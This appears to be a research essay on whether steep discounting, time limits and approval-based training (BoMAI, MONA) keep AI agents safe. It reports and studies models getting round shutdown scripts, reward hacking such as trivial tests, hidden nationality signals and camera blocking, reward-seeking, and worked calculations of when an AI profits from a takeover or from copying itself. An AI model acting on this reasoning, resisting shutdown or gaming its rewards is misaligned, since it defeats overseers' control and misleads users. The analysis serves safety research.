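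Cooperation appeared even when the copying took place after every step, so that no score covered more than one reward. The outer process does not, then, need to look further ahead than the inner one for this to happen. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, and is therefore collecting the benefit. In a separate test that supports this, they gave the game to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0 and no population. In three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, its estimates came mostly from defecting after defecting and cooperating after cooperating, and the two ended up about equal.

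As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the game at every step, so that a different learner got the benefit of cooperating. Cooperation then fell to nearly its original level in most settings, but it still reached 20% with ten learners and copying at every step.

The remedy did not work in a larger simulation of a news service, where the program only had to predict what users would click. Population-based training made the program more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, which made clicks easier to predict. The effect appeared only above 60% accuracy, so tests of less accurate programs would not have revealed it.

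Each agent in the first game had a single adjustable number and looked at most one step ahead, so it would be a stretch to say that the agents had far-sighted aims. But the experiment does show that setting γ = 0 in the learning formula does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour if some other process also selects among the agents. *Non-myopia stories* points out that engineers do this kind of selection when they compare training runs and keep the best, though the effect may be too weak to matter and nobody seems to have measured it.

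### What trained models pursue

Experiments from the second half of 2026 directly examine the aims of large models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on what it thinks its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while the developer's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over leadership's.

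The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, applied this to several stages of a training run of the o3 model that included no safety training. Later stages sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer, the model's preference stayed small and changed comparatively little between stages. In a further test, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Its belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in a late version than in an early one.

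The measure was checked on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The gap between the two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model, which had learned this behavior less strongly, showed a much smaller change.

The o3 result comes from one training run, and the measure does not show how far ahead the model looks. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants approval so that developers will not modify it. Seeking approval for its own sake might end with the episode, but the aim of avoiding modification extends beyond it.

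A few months later, Apollo Research found a model that did consider effects beyond the episode. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests of a successor to GLM-5. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely in future, and took this into account when choosing its action. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning.

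An ordinary training formula doesn't count rewards from later episodes, so even γ = 1 would not directly teach a model to care about its future versions. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit grew out of reasoning about graders and rewards during training. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them. However, the evidence is a set of selected transcripts, and a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its actions.

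Training can spread a habit that it never rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In the paper's simplest experiment, reward depends only on the quality of an action, and a second trait tends to accompany quality. Training made that trait more common. When the researchers made the correlation negative, the trait became rarer.

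This can happen quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts involve planning beyond the episode, and that these attempts average a reward of 0.6 while the rest average 0.5, perhaps because they are also more careful in other ways. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the share that plan beyond the episode rises to 1.2% after one round. If their advantage persists, they are the majority after 26 rounds, even though no reward ever depended on anything outside the episode.

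Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general account of such pressures and tests it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. As the number of environments grows, the agent gets less practice at tricks that work in only one, but it can practise a general strategy in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough.

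In the experiment on correlated traits, the same mathematics meant that a trait could not spread if none of the model's possible actions displayed it, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. Whether training can make a model plan past the end of its episodes therefore depends partly on whether the model already does so occasionally, as GLM-5.3 does.

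## The argument that steep discounting keeps an agent safe

Suppose a developer could give an agent exactly the γ it wanted, and chose a low one. The agent would seem to have no reason to behave well for months in order to seize control of something later, because the prize would have almost no weight. Written out, the argument that this makes the agent safe has four premises:

1. The agent maximises discounted reward, and its designer knows γ.
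2. Harmful plans pay off only after a long delay.
3. The stakes of those plans stay below the break-even ratio for that delay.
4. Whatever pays in the short run is harmless.

If all four hold, the agent never carries out a harmful plan.

An ideal agent with a known γ satisfies the first premise by definition. It would also have no motive to change its γ, since exponential discounting is time-consistent. But training a system with a given γ does not guarantee that it will discount at that rate, and language models may have no settled γ at all. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) found that models discounted the future several times less steeply than people do, and that this preference was unstable across contexts. The other premises can fail even for an ideal agent.

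### Ten paperclips now or the Earth next week

*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* (aphyer, November 2021), a post on the AI safety discussion forum LessWrong, gives a worked version of the argument. A developer is testing an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI gets a chance to steal resources and make 10 extra paperclips, which the developer's precautions should prevent. If it doesn't steal them, the developer can't tell whether the precautions worked or the AI is behaving well to gain people's trust, so that it can take over the world a week later and turn the Earth into 6 × 10^27 paperclips, about one for every gram.

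aphyer's remedy is to make the AI discount by 35% per hour, so that γ is 0.65 and a step is one hour. A week is 168 hours, and 0.65 to the power 168 is about 3.7 × 10^(−32). The takeover is therefore worth 0.00022 paperclips today. The AI takes the 10 if it can, and reveals what it is like.

aphyer proposes steep discounting for a test, not for running a finished product. It suits a test because a developer learns more about a safeguard from an AI that tries to break it right away than from one that waits. But a steeply discounting AI has no reason to spend a week preparing its attempt, so the test covers only quick attacks.

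The margin is also smaller than the values 0.00022 and 10 suggest. The takeover loses by a factor of about 45,000, but at this γ that is only 25 hours of discounting. Although the effective horizon is under 3 hours, the stake ratio of 6 × 10^26 gives a reach of 143 hours, so the AI would forgo the 10 paperclips if it could finish the takeover in just under six days instead of seven. A larger prize would have the same effect. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10^33 grams, and that many paperclips in a week are worth 74 now. A much smaller prize is also enough if it comes sooner. Capturing a factory and having a million paperclips 24 hours later is worth 32 now.

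The calculation also omits what the AI loses when the developer switches it off for stealing. If it normally makes 6 paperclips an hour, its production from the next hour on is worth 6 × 0.65/0.35, or about 11 paperclips. It would then refuse the bait of 10 paperclips to avoid being switched off, and its good behaviour would again give the developer no evidence about the precautions. The test works only if the bait is worth more than about 1.9 hours of ordinary output.

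aphyer's answer to a faster or larger takeover is to discount more steeply. For larger prizes this works well, because the reach depends on the logarithm of the stakes. Raising the discount from 35% to 36% per hour is enough to make the Sun lose. Speed is much harder to offset. If the AI could convert the Earth in a day, the discount would have to be above 92% per hour, and at that rate the AI would not spend an hour on anything unless it paid about 13 times as much as what it could have immediately. If the takeover needed only an hour, γ would have to be below 2 × 10^(−27). The developer has to know the shortest time in which the AI could succeed, which is hard to know about an AI that may be cleverer than its developer.

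The post also suggests making each paperclip worth half as much as the one before, starting at 1, so that the total can never exceed 2. Ten paperclips now are then worth 1.998, while turning the whole universe into paperclips one minute later is worth 1.986 after discounting, so the AI takes the ten. With this reward, it would wait only about 8 seconds for the universe of paperclips.

*Chaining the evil genie*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the best defence of such a cap. If an AI's goal is to build exactly one paperclip and it already has a paperclip factory, it gains nothing by subjugating humanity. It will use the factory as long as that is easier.

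A cap removes the problem of enormous prizes, but it also reduces the value of honest work. Once the AI has its ten paperclips, the eleventh is worth about 0.001, and all the paperclips after the tenth are together worth about 0.002, or twice as much. The AI will therefore give up the next paperclip for a takeover that yields its paperclips within 1.6 hours, but will prefer the next paperclip to any slower takeover. The cap stops protecting people when the AI runs out of wire and has no honest work left, because it then has nothing to give up, and the remaining 0.002 makes a takeover of any length worth starting.

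Both versions depend on the AI having the objective the developer intended. aphyer concedes this, and adds that by default the AI would seize control of its clock and set it back as far as it could. The AI would gain from this only if its objective refers to the clock's reading rather than to elapsed time. Similarly, an agent has reason to remove a ceiling on its rewards only if the ceiling is not part of its objective.

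### How soon seizing control can pay

The premise that harmful plans take a long time has some intuitive support. Armies, factories and governments are slow to change, and an AI that seized power would still need time to use it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI would rationally try to take over only if it cared about consequences far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to be useful to it. An AI that only cares about bringing someone coffee within five minutes has no reason to attempt a takeover if it cannot complete one in that time.

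Carlsmith regards the case that AI systems will meet this condition as somewhat hazy. Developers will want systems that can, say, make money over the next year, which requires a horizon of at least a year. That doesn't mean the systems will care about the whole future, which the classic arguments for AI risk often assume. How long a horizon is adequate also depends on how fast the AI can act. His coffee example has a deadline, but a discounted agent has none, so whether its horizon is adequate depends on the size of the prize as well as the delay.

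Some benefits of seizing control are not distant at all. In a simple model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, the benefit is that nobody can switch the agent off, and it begins at the next step. The agent earns 1 per step, and at every step its operators shut it down for good with probability p. It can instead spend one step seizing control, at a cost C, and then earn 1 per step forever. The two options are worth

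cooperating: 1/(1−γ(1−p))

seizing control: −C + γ/(1−γ)

With C = 0, seizing control is better when γ exceeds (1−√p)/(1−p), which simplifies to 1/(1+√p). For a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the threshold is about 0.91, an effective horizon of 11 steps. An agent just above this threshold seizes control even though the operators would leave it running for 100 steps on average, and shutdown would probably come after its effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 and the same risk, seizing control is worthwhile for C up to 48.75, nearly 49 steps' worth of reward.

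At γ = 0.5 the agent never seizes control, however likely shutdown is. Saklakov comments that such an agent is less worrisome but may be ineffective at long tasks. The same limit of one half guarantees strict short-sightedness when no reward exceeds the one at stake. It applies here because the agent gives up a reward of 1 during the takeover and never earns more than 1 per step afterwards.

That makes the result fragile. Suppose control also raises the agent's reward to 10 per step. Then seizing control is worth 10γ/(1−γ), which beats cooperating whenever γ is above 0.1, even if the operators would never have shut the agent down. Or suppose the agent can keep working while it disables the off switch, so that it loses no reward (C = 0). Then it gains at every γ above 0. But a takeover always succeeds in this model, and a real chance of failure would make the agent more cautious.

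More capable agents can bring large payoffs nearer, but "horizon" can refer to capability as well as planning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR put the longest time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. This figure measures what a model can do, not how much it values later rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use the same term for the future moment at which an agent evaluates outcomes, which is much closer to a planning horizon.

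One of their experiments shows how much a model's ability and its planning can differ. They asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. The small model they studied most closely still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Of the 30 models tested, only some leading commercial ones chose the smaller sum in at least 95% of cases when there was a deadline.

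METR's measure matters indirectly to the safety argument. If a model can do 27 hours of human work in one hour, it discounts the payoff over one hour rather than 27. At a discount of 35% per hour, that raises the payoff's weight from about 0.000009 to 0.65, with no change in γ.

### The conflict with usefulness

A developer can make an agent ignore future rewards by setting γ = 0. It is harder to find a γ that blocks harmful plans and still lets the agent do work whose rewards come later.

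Suppose a useful plan has a stake ratio of S₁ at a delay of T₁ steps, and a harmful plan has a stake ratio of S₂ at T₂ steps. The agent carries out the useful plan if S₁ exceeds the break-even ratio γ^(−T₁). Taking logarithms, this means

−ln γ < ln(S₁)/T₁

It rejects the harmful plan if S₂ is below γ^(−T₂), which means

−ln γ > ln(S₂)/T₂

Some γ satisfies both only if

ln(S₁)/T₁ > ln(S₂)/T₂

Suppose the useful plan doubles the agent's reward after 100 steps, and the harmful one multiplies it by a million after 1,000 steps. The agent will carry out the useful plan only if γ is above 0.9931, but it will carry out the harmful one whenever γ is above 0.9863. Any agent patient enough for the useful plan will therefore also carry out the harmful one. If the harmful plan takes 10,000 steps instead, its threshold rises to 0.9986, and an agent with γ between 0.9931 and 0.9986 will carry out only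 the useful plan.

Each side of the condition is a rate of return. Doubling in 100 steps is a gain of 0.7% per step, and a millionfold gain in 1,000 steps is 1.4% per step. Discounting rules out plans whose return per step is too low, regardless of whether they harm people. It therefore prevents harm only when the harmful plan has a lower return per step than honest work.

The table gives the delay that the harmful plan must exceed for a usable γ to exist, if the useful plan takes 100 steps.

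| Stake ratio of the harmful plan | Useful plan pays 1.1 times | Useful plan pays 2 times | Useful plan pays 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,248 steps | 997 steps | 300 steps |
| 1 million | 14,495 steps | 1,993 steps | 600 steps |
| 1 trillion | 28,991 steps | 3,986 steps | 1,200 steps |
| 6 × 10^26 (the paperclip example) | 64,693 steps | 8,896 steps | 2,678 steps |

Most ordinary work, such as maintaining a machine or checking a calculation, is like the left column, in that it gives up a little now for slightly more later. A γ high enough to allow such work also lets an agent wait much longer for a very large reward. In the paperclip example, γ must be below 0.693 per hour to keep the AI from waiting a week for the Earth. At any such γ, the AI will wait less than two hours to double its reward. It would not spend a morning building a better paperclip machine unless the machine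 were many times better.

aphyer sees a related problem for testing. If modelling its programmers or improving its own thinking brings no immediate payoff, the AI may never develop the intelligence that the developer wants to test. A comment under the post calls extreme discounting a handicap that developers would eventually remove, since people do want AI to care about the future. The agent they then released would have a γ that they had not tested.

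A developer can make steep discounting more likely to keep the agent safe by rewarding useful work sooner. If the doubling comes after 50 steps instead of 100, the harmful plan needs to take only about 1,000 steps, instead of 2,000, for discounting to deter it. This is probably the best reply to the conflict, although someone then has to judge the value of unfinished work.

The condition is also hard to check because it must hold for every harmful plan open to the agent, including ones the developer has not thought of. S₂ depends on what the agent gives up, so if the agent can prepare by giving up only a tenth as much, S₂ is ten times larger. In the example with a useful doubling, that adds 332 steps to the required delay.

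The delays also change as the agent improves. With γ = 0.997, near the middle of the range that works when the harmful plan needs 10,000 steps, a millionfold gain outweighs the discounting only if it arrives within just under 4,600 steps. An agent that learned to do the harm a little over twice as fast would therefore go ahead. If greater ability shortened useful work by the same factor, a lower γ could again deter the harm while keeping the useful work worthwhile. But the developer would have to notice the change and retrain the agent before the harmful plan became worthwhile.

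### Harm that pays at once

The best argument that short-run behaviour is harmless is that it leaves little time to do damage, and that people can guard against quick, simple misdeeds more easily than against a year of patient deception. This is plausible for a weak system. But a discount factor does not make an agent prefer harmless actions, and steep discounting makes it give little weight to distant damage as well as distant rewards.

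Suppose a machine makes one paperclip an hour for as long as the AI looks after it. At γ = 0.65, all that production is worth 2.86 paperclips to the AI, so it will wreck the machine to get 3 paperclips now. Chichilnisky's planner lets the forest die for the same reason. Another comment under *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* points out that the AI would also accept a plan that made a few paperclips immediately and destroyed the universe tomorrow. The destruction would have almost no weight in the AI's decision, though it would not be the AI's aim.

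Steep discounting also makes penalties weaker deterrents. If the AI earns 10 paperclips an hour, it would give up less than a thousandth of a paperclip now to avoid being permanently shut down in 24 hours. Its overseers would have to catch misbehaviour within an hour or two for the threat to matter, and human review often takes days.

A series of short plans can also look like a long one. Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 per hour for each running copy of itself, and a copy can spend an hour installing another copy on someone else's computer instead of earning that reward. With γ = 0.65, the new copy makes up for the lost reward within two hours, since 0.65 + 0.42 is more than 1. So the program copies itself, and an hour later every copy faces the same choice. If nothing stops it, the number of copies doubles every hour and reaches nearly 17 million after a day. This is faster than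 the 54% hourly growth needed to offset the discount. A program with an effective horizon of 2.9 hours can therefore acquire enormous resources without ever giving weight to a distant goal.

Experiments on shutdown give a milder example. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. Whatever their motives, they stood to gain only the next few problems within the task, so even a steeply discounting agent might behave this way.

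Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that such results show much about catastrophes. The models' resistance did no harm, and telling them to comply reduced it to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, though only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. These are good reasons not to read the study as evidence of a drive to survive, but clear instructions accounted for most of the reduction and γ for none of it.

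Another objection is that a steeply discounting AI could build one that discounts the future much less. An exponentially discounted agent has no reason to change its own γ, but its successors need not share that γ. A comment under aphyer's post notes that the first AI would not care about the difference, as long as the new AI did the right things in its first few minutes.

The arithmetic supports this, except that the original AI does have a reason to control its successor's early behaviour. A far-sighted successor might neglect paperclips at first in order to prepare a takeover, and the original AI would object to that. But at γ = 0.65, everything after the first 24 hours carries only 0.003% of the total weight. If building a successor that stays short-sighted after that takes even slightly more effort, the original AI won't do it. The developer could forbid the AI to build successors, which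 might work, but the safety would then come from the prohibition rather than the discounting.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume about γ

People hope for short-sighted agents because they worry that far-sighted ones would seek power whatever their goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the best-known formal support for this worry in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best return an agent could get from the next step onwards, rescaled to a value per step.

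Their main example has two rooms and a shutdown state. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent cannot stay in one of its states and must go straight back to the other. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 at every γ, because a shut-down agent has no choices left and gets one random reward forever. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards.

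The power of the left-hand room, measured from the state where the agent can stay, is 0.58 when γ = 1 and 0.61 when γ = 0.5, and it approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 0. An agent that cares only about the next step can choose between two states in either room, and it ignores the fact that one of them will force it to leave. Under steep discounting, the room with more lasting options loses its advantage, but shutdown is still worse than either room.

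Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold at every γ, but only where the futures open to the agent after one action contain an exact copy of those open after another, with the states relabelled. They say this condition is hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable results, including the general one about avoiding shutdown, are for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, which they treat as γ = 1. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

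In these theorems, "most" means that for any reward function, among all the versions made by shuffling its rewards among the states, at least as many favour keeping options open as favour the reverse. Saklakov cites the work for the stronger claim that almost any reward function leads an agent to prevent its own shutdown. That claim doesn't follow from the theorems, and his own formula contradicts it at γ = 0.5.

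The theorems also do not show that a steeply discounted agent avoids seeking power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* explains that γ changes which action counts as seeking power. At γ = 0, in a deterministic setting, the power-seeking action is the one that leads to the state with the most possible next states. At γ = 1, staying put seeks as much power as any other action, because the agent can still go everywhere later. A greedy agent might therefore gather short-term power where a patient agent would gather long-term power.

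Some philosophers question whether theorems like these show much about catastrophe at any γ. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the stronger claim that the agent would pursue power until it had permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help most people reach their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument for existential risk depends on the stronger claim, and Thorstad raises three objections to the idea that Turner and colleagues have established it.

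Avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity. An agent that tries to keep its options open might have reason to keep people around, and its goals might include their welfare.

Another argument uses Dreamland, an invented large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. So either developers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or the number of states in a region is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but that answer also undermines the inference that agents will avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one state.

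The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what a shuffled version of them would favour. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could in principle have had a robber's values, but it doesn't follow that this could easily have happened. An AI's values likewise depend on how its developers train it.

These objections seem strong against the step from counting reward functions to predicting catastrophe. They give less support to the claim that training will produce good values, which Thorstad bases partly on the moral understanding that language models display in conversation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea that power is useful for most goals has some truth but often predicts little, because an agent's options may not differ clearly in how much power they bring. The idea predicts more when an agent has a chance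 of absolute or nearly absolute power. Those cases also have the largest stake ratios, so steep discounting offers the least protection in them.

None of Thorstad's three objections depends on γ. If he is right that an agent's concern for people can outweigh its interest in power, that concern could restrain even an agent that does not discount. Steep discounting might weaken the restraint, because an agent that counts human welfare as part of its reward also discounts people's future welfare. At γ = 0.65 per hour, it would hardly count their welfare next week.

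## Fixed time limits and approval in place of discounting

However steeply an agent discounts, a large enough future reward can outweigh an immediate one, no matter how long the delay. A designer can prevent this by giving zero weight to all rewards after a certain step. Several proposals for safer agents do this, and one of them has an overseer consider the long-term effects that the agent ignores.

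### Zero weight and small weight

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a larger one. One version discounts with γ = 0.99, while the other doesn't discount but counts only the rewards of the present step and the next 99. The table shows how large the later reward must be for each version to wait.

| Delay of the later reward | Discounting, γ = 0.99 | Limit of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
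| 50 steps | More than 1.65 | More than 1 |
| 99 steps | More than 2.70 | More than 1 |
| 100 steps | More than 2.73 | No reward is large enough |
| 1,000 steps | More than 23,164 | No reward is large enough |

For a reward of 25,000 after 1,000 steps, the discounting agent waits, while the limited agent takes the immediate reward of 1. No larger reward would change the limited agent's choice, because it gives zero weight to anything past its limit. Within that limit, however, it is more patient than the discounting agent and will wait 99 steps for a reward of 1.01.

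A fixed time limit also removes the incentive to make small sacrifices for rewards that arrive after the limit. The discounting agent would give up 0.001 of reward for a key that brings a reward of 1 after 500 steps, whereas the limited agent would give up nothing. If taking the key requires no sacrifice, the limited agent is indifferent and may still pick it up. It is also indifferent to any damage that happens after the limit.

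The designer can count the limit from the present step or from the start of an episode. A limit counted from the present step moves with the agent and makes it change its mind. With a moving limit of 10 steps, an agent at step 0 will take a reward of 1 even if doing so destroys a reward of 100 due at step 15. At step 6, when the 100 is within the limit, it would refuse 99 to protect it. Counting from the start of the episode fixes the end date and avoids such reversals, because a reward due after that date never starts to count.

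### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that chooses its actions to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards in the current episode. Each episode has a fixed maximum length. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step has a reward of 0.

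The agent can't affect the outside world while the door is shut, and by the time the door opens it has received all its reward for that episode. A plan that works through the outside world therefore can't increase the total reward the agent is maximising, however much power the plan would bring.

The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and it may not be able to learn this from experience alone. It could model the reward as the number the operator typed, or as the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit everything the agent has seen. An agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into tampering with the computer later.

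Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's starting probability by β, a number below 1. With β = 0.1, a model that needs 20 more cells starts out 10^20 times less probable, other things equal. A model that follows the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that follows only the room, so the agent should settle on the smaller model.

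In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) prove two main results. First, in the long run, the agent collects at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes but less and less often. Second, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onward, the agent plans only with models in which its actions cannot affect its rewards through the outside world. They stress that the agent's resulting belief is true, so greater intelligence should not undo the result.

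The safety proof assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that an accurate model in which reward can be gained through the outside world needs more memory than the true one. The first assumption makes the agent impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The evidence for the memory assumption is only indirect. Memory use rose with the size of the environment among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard.

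The result also doesn't cover early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, especially since the mentor could demonstrate it, but they don't prove it.

### One step of reward plus an overseer's approval

The boxed agent can still plan across a whole episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shorten the limit to a single step with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want, by combining two or more steps that would not have been enough on their own.

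Ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected return, while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r₀ + A

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action and A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. At the fork with 10 now or 200 after four steps, an agent with γ = 0 and no approval takes the 10. With approval, it heads for the 200 if the overseer values the first step toward it at more than 10.

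In a variant, the agent also counts rewards up to a chosen number of steps ahead, and approval replaces later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with a discount factor, which only makes the influence of later rewards fade gradually. Rewards beyond the cut-off can still affect the agent indirectly, however. An agent that looks ten steps ahead must consider how it will act at step nine, and training will have shaped that action using rewards up to step 19. The researchers say this indirect influence has effects that are hard to predict, but probably milder than those of training on the whole episode.

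### What the agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, its test used a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced higher rewards than MONA but worse code, as measured by separate, thorough tests.

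Steep discounting would not have prevented this in an ideal agent. A trivial test can earn as much first-step reward as a thorough one, so an agent that gives the second step any positive weight will prefer the trivial test, even for a tiny gain. The code carried a penalty of 0.002 per character, for example, so returning the list unsorted saved only 0.016. If the second step has zero weight, the agent has no reason to prefer either test.

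The second environment was a loan office. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

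MONA reached roughly that score, and ordinary training exceeded it, even though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, who were marked for acceptance in the data, than for English ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, that model's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed the same.

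In one experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward. The ordinarily trained model still hid nationality. They suspect that the model was disinclined to mention it before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended solution earns a little under 1. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and earn nearly 2. This exploit became more common as the planning horizon grew. Shorter horizons prevented it, but when the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. MONA training also removed the exploit from an agent that always used it at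 the start.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced the simplest version of this experiment and summarised Google DeepMind's released results for neural-network agents. Heath then replaced the perfect approval, which came from a known good solution, with approval from classifiers trained on examples.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
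|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent mostly failed at the task, and an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit the camera. It was also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most of Heath's results come from single runs. Longer training might produce either a competent agent or a new exploit.

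### Where Google DeepMind places the method

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. It lists MONA among "safer design patterns", which give up some performance for safety and strengthen the plan's main defences, such as better oversight and monitoring. Within these patterns, it groups MONA with methods that limit how hard an agent optimises. Shah and colleagues expect some of the other methods, such as accepting the first action that is good enough, to reduce performance too much.

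Short-sighted training without approval might leave an agent incapable of long-term planning. Approval is meant to restore that ability. Shah and colleagues argue that people can often give good approval even to an AI more capable than they are. For example, a programmer may recognise that a test covers an important case without having thought of the test. Shah and colleagues add that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval, although short-sighted training gives it much less scope to do so.

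MONA would probably lose some performance permanently. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that expert observers at first took for a mistake. An overseer who agreed with them would not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding it. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could still detect and correct.

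### How large stakes can return

Approval can make an agent with a fixed time limit act on rewards beyond that limit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the exact return that the best policy would earn from the next state onwards, a MONA agent acts like an ideal agent with no time limit. The overseer's approval then determines how much an enormous reward a thousand steps away counts. This protects people because the overseer has to foresee the reward and want the agent to pursue it. An overseer who doesn't foresee a takeover gives no extra approval to its first step, and one who does foresee it can refuse to approve that step.

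This protection weakens as approval depends more on actual outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging copy of the model would make from the summary. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. A prediction market could fail similarly. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the price was high. If the overseer instead lets the episode finish and approves whatever earned the most reward, the method becomes equivalent to ordinary training.

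Large rewards can also arrive before the limit. A MONA agent writing code can, in a single step, look up the expected answers in its tests and return them one by one. It also has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. The boxed agent gains from an answer that convinces the operator, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure safe, because people can find the errors and try again. They worry more that the agent might threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

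An outsider can also offer an AI rewards that arrive within its time limit. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that an AI that wants only reward, or something similar, may take so few resources to satisfy that other people or AIs can recruit it for their own attempts to take power. The AI could then help carry out a recruiter's long-term plan without caring about the long term itself.

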